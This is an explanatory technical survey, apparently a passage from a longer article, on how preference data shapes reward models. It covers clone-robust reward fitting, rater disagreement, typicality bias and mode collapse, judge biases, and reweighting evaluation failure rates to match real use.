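Before the copy is added, the Bradley–Terry fit scores the clear guide 0.16 points below the brief answer, which predicts that 54% of raters would choose the brief answer over the clear guide. After the copy is added, the fit scores the clear guide 0.27 points above the brief answer, and the prediction falls to 43%. The true share of raters who would choose the brief answer is 70% in both cases.

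Reinforcement learning can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behaviour. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(kΔ), where Δ is the first response's reward minus the second's. A weaker penalty for drifting from the original model makes k larger. If k is 10, the change from −0.16 to +0.27 makes the odds of the clear guide against the brief answer about 70 times higher.

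Near-copies are common in preference data because the responses usually come from language models, which often word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings depends on sampling and filtering as well as on human preference. The number of near-copies therefore affects the learned reward even when raters judge every pair carefully. Developers can merge exact copies before training, as they do with web pages, but paraphrases are harder to find.

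### A definition of robustness

In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding near-identical candidates doesn't change which candidate, or which group of clones, wins. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this idea to reward models. Suppose someone adds a new response x′ within a distance ε of an existing response x. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ above zero, a small enough ε guarantees two things:

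- The rewards of x and x′ differ by at most δ.
- The reward of every existing response changes by at most δ.

This requirement is stricter than the voting condition, which concerns only the winner. It applies when the comparisons in the data match the whole population's preferences, because with fewer comparisons even a near-copy could add useful information.

Procaccia and colleagues construct a population with three types of rater and three responses to prove that standard fitting fails this test. Response a beats b with 64% of the vote, b beats c with 64%, and c beats a with 55%, so a has the highest average win rate. After an exact copy of c is added, b wins comfortably against both copies and a loses narrowly to both, so b overtakes a in average win rate. The copy is at distance zero from the original, so no choice of ε could prevent the change.

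### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues then tested the effect on language-model data. GPT-4o mini wrote short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model also played the raters, with instructions to act as one of three types:

| Share of raters | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
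| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

One dataset contained 1,000 comparisons among art, food and romance. A second dataset of 1,000 comparisons also included restaurants, a near-copy of food. The researchers trained small neural networks on each dataset and averaged the results over 20 runs. Romance had the highest average reward without the restaurant descriptions, but art had the highest when they were included.

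The raters' tastes explain the change. If each type always followed its instructions, romance would beat art 70% to 30%, art would beat food 70% to 30%, and food would beat romance 60% to 40%. The average win rates would be 55% for romance and 50% for art. If raters treated restaurants exactly like food, romance would fall to 50% and art would rise to 57%.

The experiment used one prompt and simulated raters whose preferences form a cycle, which makes the ranking easy to change. Adding restaurant descriptions also raised the share of food-related descriptions from a third to a half, a much larger change than adding one paraphrase. Procaccia and colleagues make no claim about how common clones are in real preference data. They note that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might mix topics rather than fall into such distinct groups.

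### Weighting responses by the space around them

Their correction gives less influence to responses with close neighbours. It treats each response as a point in a space of possible responses. The weight w(x) is the share of that space that lies closer to x than to any other response in the data. The fitting objective then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

L(r) = −Σ w(x) w(y) p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y))

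The objective also includes a similarly weighted penalty on large rewards. The fitted rewards now rank responses by their weighted average win rate against other responses, where two near-copies count as roughly one response.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights by placing responses at three corners of a unit square, then adding a fourth response close to one of the three.

| Position of response | Weight before | Weight after |
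|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes most of the original's weight because it lies between the original and much of the square. Their combined weight is 0.420, compared with 0.375 for the original alone, and this difference shrinks as the copy moves closer to the original. In the running example, if each of the three kinds of response fills a third of the space and the two rambling guides split their third equally, the average win rates of the brief answer and the clear guide return to 70% and 65%.

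The proof that this method is robust assumes that raters value neighbouring responses similarly. In the Paris experiment, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same when restaurants were added to the weighted fit. But the software measured distance between text embeddings, and a small change in wording can greatly change a response's value, so a recipe with a cup of salt may lie very close to one with a teaspoon.

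The weights also depend on the boundaries of the space. Procaccia and colleagues used a cube with up to 1,500 dimensions and estimated each weight from 100,000 random points, but they acknowledge that much of the cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer. When they repeated the test with a space closer to the actual responses, romance remained the top topic whether or not restaurants were included. Berriaud's *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) develops a more general theory of weights that near-duplicates share, but developers still have to decide which responses count as close.

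Another obstacle is that the theory assumes many comparisons of every pair of responses, but in practice a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first clustering similar responses and treating each cluster as one option.

### When the reward model contradicts every rater

A real reward model computes all its scores from shared features, so it cannot adjust each score separately. Near-duplicates can therefore cause errors even on pairs where all the raters agree.

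*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) uses a single rater to show how near-duplicates can change the learned reward. In a version with specific numbers, each response has two features: a is (1, 0), b is (0, 0) and c is (−0.1, 0.1). The rater's score is half the first feature plus the second, which gives a 0.5, c 0.05 and b 0. The reward model also computes a weighted sum of the features, but its two weights must form a vector of length 1.

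Because b and c are near-copies, the comparisons of a with b and of a with c both fit better with a large weight on the first feature. The comparison of b with c fits better with a large weight on the second, but b and c are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit. The best weights are about 1.00 and 0.05, which give b a reward of 0 and c a reward of about −0.1. The model therefore ranks b above c, although the only rater preferred c.

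Disagreement among raters can limit the rewards in a similar way, even without an explicit rule. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist in more flexible reward models, including small neural networks with bounded parameters. These are specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often deployed reward models make such errors.

Under idealised assumptions, a reward that adds up weighted features respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons are chosen so that the differences between paired responses have equal lengths and point evenly in all directions. This reward can still contradict a majority preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the fitting method, and proves that the resulting rewards respect unanimous preferences, as well as majority preferences when these don't form a cycle.

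### An average that comparisons cannot reveal

The results also depend on whose preferences the data contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If including this information inconveniences 80% of users by 1 point and benefits the other 20% by 10 points, the average benefit is 1.2 points per user. But a response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons with one that leaves it out.

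More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with two groups of raters, no algorithm can always recover the average reward from pooled comparisons. Their proof uses two populations that produce identical data. In the first, every rater values b at 0.69 points more than a, so a third of choices go to a. In the second, half the raters might value b at 6.9 points more than a, while the other half value it at 0.69 points less. A third of choices still go to a, but b's average advantage is 3.1 points. Strengthening the preference of the raters who favour b in the second population can widen the gap between the two averages without limit.

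Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ranking responses by average win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average reward if raters' deviations from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because users differ far more about the grant information than about other content. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two linked comparisons from each rater can reveal the mixture of preferences that single comparisons hide.

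### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, but much of it comes from differences in taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded their causes:

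| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The percentages are rough because the samples were small, and one disagreement can have several causes. Even so, length came up about twice as often as factual and other errors. Some MultiPref raters also disagreed about whether or how a model should refuse a request.

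A rater may also have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people sometimes answer only because the task requires it, or form an opinion on the spot that different wording would have changed. In an analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harmfulness judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues consider it reasonable to combine ratings when raters understand the question the same way, their views are stable and the form records those views accurately. They think many comparisons between clearly better and worse responses meet these conditions.

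### What a majority label hides

Developers often replace several raters' choices with one majority label before training the reward model, so a 51–49 split and a unanimous vote produce the same label. Zhang and colleagues found this effect in a reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores. The model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and by 1.34 points when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every rater's label made reward models less decisive overall, but they still did not clearly distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

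Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a range of scores, and it was clearly better than a standard reward model at identifying disputed pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar idea on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted a distribution of scores did so 13.4% of the time when it ranked responses by the low end of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

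Fitting rewards to majority labels also changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that it produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by majority vote. In the running example, the brief answer wins under this rule with or without the extra rambling guide. But when majority preferences form a cycle, copies can still change the result.

### Voting rules that resist copies

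Other voting rules are more resistant to near-duplicates. Ranked Pairs accepts the majority results one by one, starting with the largest margin, and skips any that would create a cycle. A maximal lottery picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other way of picking would beat it more than half the time on average. The table applies these rules to the three-response cycle that Procaccia and colleagues constructed, and its last row shows a proportional rule described below.

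| Rule | Original three responses | After adding an exact copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | a wins | b wins |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | b wins |
| Ranked Pairs | a wins | a wins |
| Maximal lottery | a 42%, b 15%, c 42% | a 42%, b 15%, c and its copy 42% together |
| Proportional rule | a 38%, b 31%, c 31% | a 29%, b 24%, c and its copy 47% together |

Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but a near-copy can, however close it is to the original. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight near-copies to a simulated set of eight AI agents and found that ranking errors generally increased. The guarantee for Ranked Pairs assumes complete rankings, whereas this test used rankings estimated from limited samples.

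Some of these rules can be used in training. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model on pairwise preferences without a reward model, aims for a maximal lottery. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training objectives that approximate Copeland and another majority-based rule, so a developer can choose the voting rule deliberately. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) extends lotteries to evaluations in which groups of raters have different preferences.

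### Representing groups in proportion

If 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another, both standard reward training and Nash learning will produce a model that always gives the first, unless a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that gives each response a share of the model's output closer to the share of raters who like it best.

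Comparisons only set an upper limit on that share. If a response wins only 30% of the vote against some rival, at most 30% of raters can rank it first. The rule takes each response's limit from its worst result, then divides the output in proportion to the limits. In the running example, the limits are 70% for the brief answer, 30% for the clear guide and 0% for the rambling guide, and adding a copy of the rambling guide changes none of them. But fair representation doesn't guarantee resistance to clones. In the cycle, c and its copy each get a share, so their combined share rises from 31% to 47%.

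Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard reward training picked films that beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but gave no share to some people's favourites. The proportional rule's picks won only 60% of the time, but it gave every film at least 49% of the share its supporters would get under exact proportionality. They also prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some representation and always choose a response that beats all its rivals.

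### The case for majority preference

If a developer wants the response that most users would choose, a majority vote in a representative sample measures that directly. The vote counts every rater equally, so a small group gains no extra influence by feeling strongly or claiming to. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Which of two responses the majority prefers also doesn't depend on what else is in the data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) makes this point about leaderboards, where adding or removing other models can change a model's average win rate but not whether it beats another particular model on most tasks.

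Average win rate can also be defended because it favours compromise. In the running example, the clear guide is everyone's first or second choice, while 30% of raters put the brief answer last. A developer could reasonably choose the guide for that reason, but the decision shouldn't depend on whether someone has added another rambling guide.

The argument for majority preference is strongest when the minority loses little, as with many disagreements about length and format. It is weaker in the Pell Grant example, where a minority has much more at stake. It also assumes the raters resemble the users and the developer wants to know what people prefer rather than which response is accurate.

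## Analyses of preference data: do raters reward the familiar?

A rater may prefer an answer partly because it resembles text they have often read. A common phrase would then win more comparisons than an equally good but unusual one, and the reward model would learn to score common phrasing higher. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference for familiar text typicality bias. They propose it as a cause of mode collapse, the narrow range of answers that trained assistants often give to open-ended requests.

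### The typicality hypothesis

The idea comes from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To measure how typical a text is, Zhang and colleagues use the log-probability that a base model (one that has only been pretrained) gives to it. They then write the learned reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

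Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r_true is the response's true quality and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the base model. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two responses to the same prompt.

If α is zero, raters have no typicality bias. If α is 0.5 and two responses are equally good, but one is twice as probable under the base model, the more probable one's reward is higher by 0.5 × log 2, or 0.35 points. In the Bradley–Terry model, raters would then choose it 59% of the time.

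### Estimating α

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They calculated each response's average log-probability per token under two base models and tested whether the more predictable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. In a second analysis, they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

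| Base model | Pairs | Estimate of α | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted | 0.49 | 0.05 |

These estimates are far enough from zero to rule out chance. Among the matched pairs, a response that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other got the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

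The researchers also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred response was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. This is weaker evidence because they could not match these pairs for correctness. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 rather than people gave the ratings.

### How the bias could narrow a model

Let β again be the strength of the penalty in reinforcement learning, here for departing from the base model. In the idealised case where training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the trained model's probabilities are

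π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Replacing r with the formula for a biased reward adds a factor of exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term affects every response equally, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. This leaves

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

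Suppose a base model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and the two are equally good. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. Since 0.6⁶ is 0.0467 and 0.4⁶ is 0.0041, the trained model gives A about 92% of the time. The bias makes A seem better because it is more common, so training makes it more common still. Without the bias, the split would have stayed at 60 to 40.

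A stronger penalty of β = 1 would weaken the effect, making the split only 65 to 35. A modest difference in quality could also outweigh the bias. At β = 0.1, the two answers would become equally common if B's true quality were 0.24 points higher, enough for unbiased raters to choose B 56% of the time. Typicality therefore matters most when many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories.

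The example probably overstates the effect on long answers. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For two 100-token answers, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 1.057, and a split of 60 to 40 becomes only about 61 to 39. For a one-word answer the average and the total are nearly the same, but an α estimated from full responses may not apply to single words.

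The bias could still have a large effect on long answers that differ more in predictability. A response one standard deviation more predictable per token than the alternative gets about 0.35 points of extra reward. At β = 0.1, that multiplies its odds by about 33, on top of any advantage it had in the base model.

### Model judges and predictable text

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to compare responses. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) identified a "familiar knowledge bias" in such judges. When a request involved an idiom or a well-known fact, the judges tended to choose a response that repeated familiar material over one that followed the instructions exactly. This was one of six biases covered by 80 hand-made tests. The tests show that the bias occurs, but not how common it is.

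Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured a related effect in 9,312 judgements by models from four families. For every family, a response won more often when the judge came from the same family as its writer, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Judges also gave each token in their own family's responses about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' responses.

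When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. They do not treat this as proof that predictability causes the effect, since something else about the responses could make them both more predictable and more attractive to the judge. The judges also chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the responses was reversed.

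Judges may prefer model-written text in general more than text from their own model family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that judges share a large preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for text from their own model. It also describes earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, in which judges gave higher scores to text they could easily predict (low-perplexity text), whoever had written it.

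Predictability explains only part of these choices. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of −0.3 to −0.4 between differences in perplexity and a judge's preference. Squaring these figures suggests perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found some self-preference even among the quarter of outputs that each judge could predict best. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions.

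Reward models show a similar but usually small effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models' scores were related to how closely a text resembled a particular language model's style. This resemblance accounted for about 1% of the variation in rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for individual models.

### Training the writer and the judge

Model judges could reinforce the narrowing of model writing if post-training makes models both write more predictably and prefer predictable writing. In September 2026, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They compared versions from successive stages of training, all with about 7 billion parameters.

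Each model version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured predictability as the average loss per token under the other family's base model. Post-training reduced this loss by 7.0% to 9.2% for OLMo-2 and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Nearly all of the reduction came during supervised fine-tuning.

Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, shown in both orders. The researchers estimated how much the choice of the "better" story depended on predictability, after adjusting for length. By their best estimates, no trained version's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. These estimates are quite uncertain because there were only ten prompts, but the upper limit on the growth was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

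The result concerns the change during training, so it does not rule out a preference that the base model already had. OLMo-2's base model favoured the more predictable story by about 2.6 points on an average pair. The stories in each pair came from different stages of training, which made it hard to separate a preference for predictable stories from a preference for a particular version's stories. The study is therefore good evidence against a large increase in the preference for predictable stories in these two small model families, but not against typicality bias in human raters.

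Training caused a more obvious problem when the researchers asked which story was "more creative". One Zephyr version chose a word-scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time. The other trained versions did not reliably choose the original either, though all of them passed the same test when asked which was "better".

### Other explanations for narrow output

Preference training can narrow a model's output even if raters have no typicality bias. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which 80% of raters prefer one response and 20% prefer another. If the base model gives the two equally often and β is 0.1, training raises the raters' 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. The trained model then gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

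Reinforcement learning with correct rewards can also favour what was already common, as in the earlier example of a standard and an unusual solution. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar result under its own assumptions.

Much of the narrowing happens before preference training begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same three stages. The Think version learned from reasoning written by two other models, and the Instruct version from a wider range of sources. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning in the answers, averaged over 15 tasks and expressed as a percentage of the base model's variety. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate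 reward model.

| Training stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety during its own fine-tuning, so the two columns are not fully independent. Even so, raters' preferences cannot directly explain a loss that occurs before the model trains on any preferences. They could have contributed indirectly if preference training had already narrowed the output of the models that wrote the fine-tuning examples.

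Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own test of Tulu, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they asked for one poem at a time, the diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. Preference training roughly halved the remaining diversity, but more than two-thirds of the total loss came from supervised fine-tuning.

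Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the loss on a set of short programming problems remained when they counted only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of that loss was a narrowing among acceptable answers.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute the assumption that training always makes models too uniform. They compare the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two answers from the target population match:

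R = (chance that two model answers match) / (chance that two target answers match)

If people choose A and B in a ratio of 60 to 40, two of their answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model gives A 92% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.85. R, the model's probability divided by people's, is then about 1.6. The model is too uniform if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

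In September 2026 Skobelev and colleagues reported that three of four instruction-tuned models had typical R values between 1.6 and 2.9 when they answered social surveys as members of particular demographic groups. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar the programs were, the four values ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models were too varied and the two Gemma models were too uniform. The human programs had all been accepted as correct, but the model programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the extra variety may be errors.

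They also prove that fine-tuning on a limited sample can leave a model either too uniform or too varied. With more than about 3,000 human survey answers, R was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. But a small sample could move R further from 1. On a US survey, one model's R rose to 2.22 before it fell back towards 1.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that more fine-tuning data made models less varied, which seems to contradict Skobelev and colleagues' result. The results probably differ because Skobelev and colleagues used answers with the variety of a human population, while Springer and colleagues used instruction data that was narrower than the pretraining text. In their controlled test with stories on 5, 14 or 48 topics, ordinary fine-tuning on fewer topics produced less varied stories. In both studies,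 fine-tuning moved the models towards the variety of the examples.

### When familiar text is better

Raters may prefer familiar wording because conventional phrases and structures are easier to follow, which is a real advantage. Less varied output can also be better. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-trained models' stories had 63% less variety than the base model's, but a model judge preferred them in over 97% of comparisons.

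Matching HelpSteer responses on correctness rules out the possibility that predictable responses won only because raters had scored them as more accurate. But equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, completeness or tone, which may make an answer both more helpful and more predictable. Length may also matter, because the opening tokens of a text are usually hard to predict, so short texts tend to be less predictable per token than long ones. If raters liked longer responses, part of the estimated α could reflect length.

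Matching on correctness scores might also hide some of the bias. If familiar wording makes a claim seem truer, raters may have given the familiar response a higher score. The matched sample would then leave out that pair, even if the two responses were equally accurate.

A better comparison would use texts that are equally good but differ in predictability, but such texts are hard to produce. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make them by raising the sampling temperature of Zephyr's final model from 1.0 to 1.3. The stories became less predictable, but some no longer made sense. One included a river that was on a map, then a question about why it was missing from the map. The two researchers rated stories for coherence without knowing which temperature had produced them. Four stories generated at 1.3 got 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, while all four generated at 1.0 got 5.

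They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and again some of the less predictable ones were incoherent. Across both attempts, they judged the more predictable story better in six of eight pairs. Eight pairs are too few to measure a general tendency, but a judge that made the same choices might have been right.

Asking people whether they share a model's preference can help show whether it reflects bias or quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this for markdown, the headings and lists common in chatbot answers. Two people gave 60 verdicts and preferred the formatted version in 57% of them. The paper treats the stronger preferences of most of its model judges as bias, but GPT-4o's preference was close to the human one and may reflect that formatted answers are easier to read. Sixty verdicts are too few to rule out that the two people had no preference.

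The test is clearer when the familiar option contains a definite error. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) paired images this way in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*. A prompt might ask for a bird on a rock with a tree stump behind it. One image shows a penguin with the stump in the right place, and the other shows a robin, a more typical bird, with the stump in the wrong place.

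Automatic evaluators often preferred the typical but incorrect image, while people's choices matched the prompt more closely. Image quality is unlikely to explain this preference, because the two sets of images had almost identical quality scores (76.34 and 76.21). The study covers images, not text, but it shows that automatic evaluators can favour a typical option when it is clearly worse.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

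Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that requires no further training. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A model tends to answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but a typical answer to a request for a distribution contains several different ones.

In creative writing, the method increased an automatic diversity score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

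| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, while for stories it came from adding the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, asking for probabilities raised a coverage score from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

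Greater variety can make training data more useful. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 1,000 synthetic mathematics questions and measured their average accuracy on three tests. The models scored 32.8% without this fine-tuning, 30.6% when the questions were requested one at a time, 34.3% when they were requested in lists, and 36.1% when the list requests also asked for probabilities.

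The basic method lowered the quality of creative writing, especially for smaller models. Versions that added a reasoning step or spread the requests over several turns improved quality in larger models. On questions with many valid answers, nearly all the answers remained correct. A model scored the creative writing, so a preference for predictable text could have exaggerated the loss. Generating several candidates takes more time and computation than generating one.

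The probabilities a model states for its answers need separate checking. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states, the average stated probabilities over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a pretraining corpus. But *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that stated probabilities for travel destinations differed greatly from how often each destination came up in repeated requests for a single answer. One request for a distribution produced 34 or 35 destinations, while repeated requests for one destination produced very little variety. Neither the stated probabilities nor the answer frequencies measure how good the destinations are.

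Asking a model for something improbable may also fail. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for stories that it would give a probability below 10%. The stories were no less predictable than usual, and only 11 of 29 pairs differed in the intended direction. They asked for one story at a time, so this did not fully test verbalized sampling.

### Training with annotations

Springer and colleagues change the training process so that fine-tuning affects how a model writes but has less effect on what it chooses to write about. Their method has three steps:

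1. During pretraining, short annotations appear before each passage and describe features such as its topic, location and characters. The model learns to predict both the annotations and the passage.
2. During fine-tuning, each good answer also has annotations, but the loss ignores nearly all of the annotation text. The model learns how to answer for a given topic, with little pressure to copy the narrow range of topics in the fine-tuning data.
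3. When a user makes a request, the model first generates annotations and then an answer that follows them. The software shows the user only the answer.

Stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter base model had an entropy of 8.56, averaged over features such as genre and location. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 6.88, while the new method kept it at 8.30, preventing about 85% of the loss in variety.

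The annotated model's accuracy differed only slightly from the ordinary model's, and not in a consistent direction. At that size, it averaged 62.3% on nine reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary model, and scored 36.4% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 35.4%. With 1 billion parameters, it was 1.1 points worse on the nine tests, and with 0.6 billion it was 1.4 points better. On stories, it balanced quality and variety better than ordinary fine-tuning did, according to a model judge's ratings.

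The method is much harder to adopt than a new prompt. Another model has to annotate the pretraining data, and the annotations replace some ordinary text. Adding them only at fine-tuning gave a 1-billion-parameter model an entropy of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model skipped the annotations before answering, its entropy fell from 8.30 to 7.01. The experiments stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the variety would survive training on human preferences.

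## Evaluation rates: sampling weights, oversampling and comparison with a baseline

A model's failure rate on a test depends on both the model and the prompts the testers chose. Testers usually want to see failures, so they pick prompts likely to provoke them. The measured failure rate can be accurate for those prompts and still be many times higher than the rate in real use.

### From a test rate to a rate in use

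Suppose half the prompts in a test are risky, such as requests for help with something dangerous, and half are ordinary. The model fails on 10% of the risky prompts and 0.1% of the ordinary ones, so its pooled failure rate is 5.05%. If only 0.2% of the prompts that users send are risky, the rate in use is

0.002 × 10% + 0.998 × 0.1% = 0.12%

The test figure is about 42 times higher, although the model behaves the same way in both places. With any number of groups, the correction is

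rate in use = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where wₖ is a group's share of real prompts and fₖ is the failure rate that the test measured for that group.

Statisticians call the prompt-by-prompt version importance weighting. Each test result gets a weight equal to its group's share of real use divided by the group's share of the test. The weight is 0.002 / 0.5 = 0.004 for a risky prompt and 0.998 / 0.5 = 1.996 for an ordinary one. A test of 10,000 prompts would produce about 500 failures on risky prompts and 5 on ordinary prompts. After weighting, the 500 count as 2 and the 5 count as about 10, which again gives a failure rate of about 0.12%.

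The calculated rate is only as accurate as the shares used in the formula. If risky prompts made up 2% of real use, the rate would be 0.30%. The formula also works only if the model fails as often on the test's risky prompts as on those users write. This is often doubtful, because testers tend to collect the hardest examples they can find.

### What oversampling buys

Testers include extra risky prompts because a random sample would contain few of them. A sample of 10,000 real prompts would contain about 20 risky ones, and a failure rate of 10% measured on 20 prompts has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. With 5,000 risky prompts, the standard error is 0.4 points.

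Oversampling risky prompts can make the estimate of the overall failure rate in use much more precise, but it can also make it less precise. The table gives the standard error of the weighted estimate from 10,000 prompts, in percentage points. In the last column, ordinary prompts fail once in a million times, so nearly all failures in use come from risky prompts.

| Risky prompts in the test | Ordinary prompts fail 0.1% of the time (rate in use 0.120%) | Ordinary prompts fail once in a million (rate in use 0.020%) |
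|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as in real use | 0.035 | 0.0142 |
| 2% | 0.032 | 0.0044 |
| 50% | 0.045 | 0.0016 |

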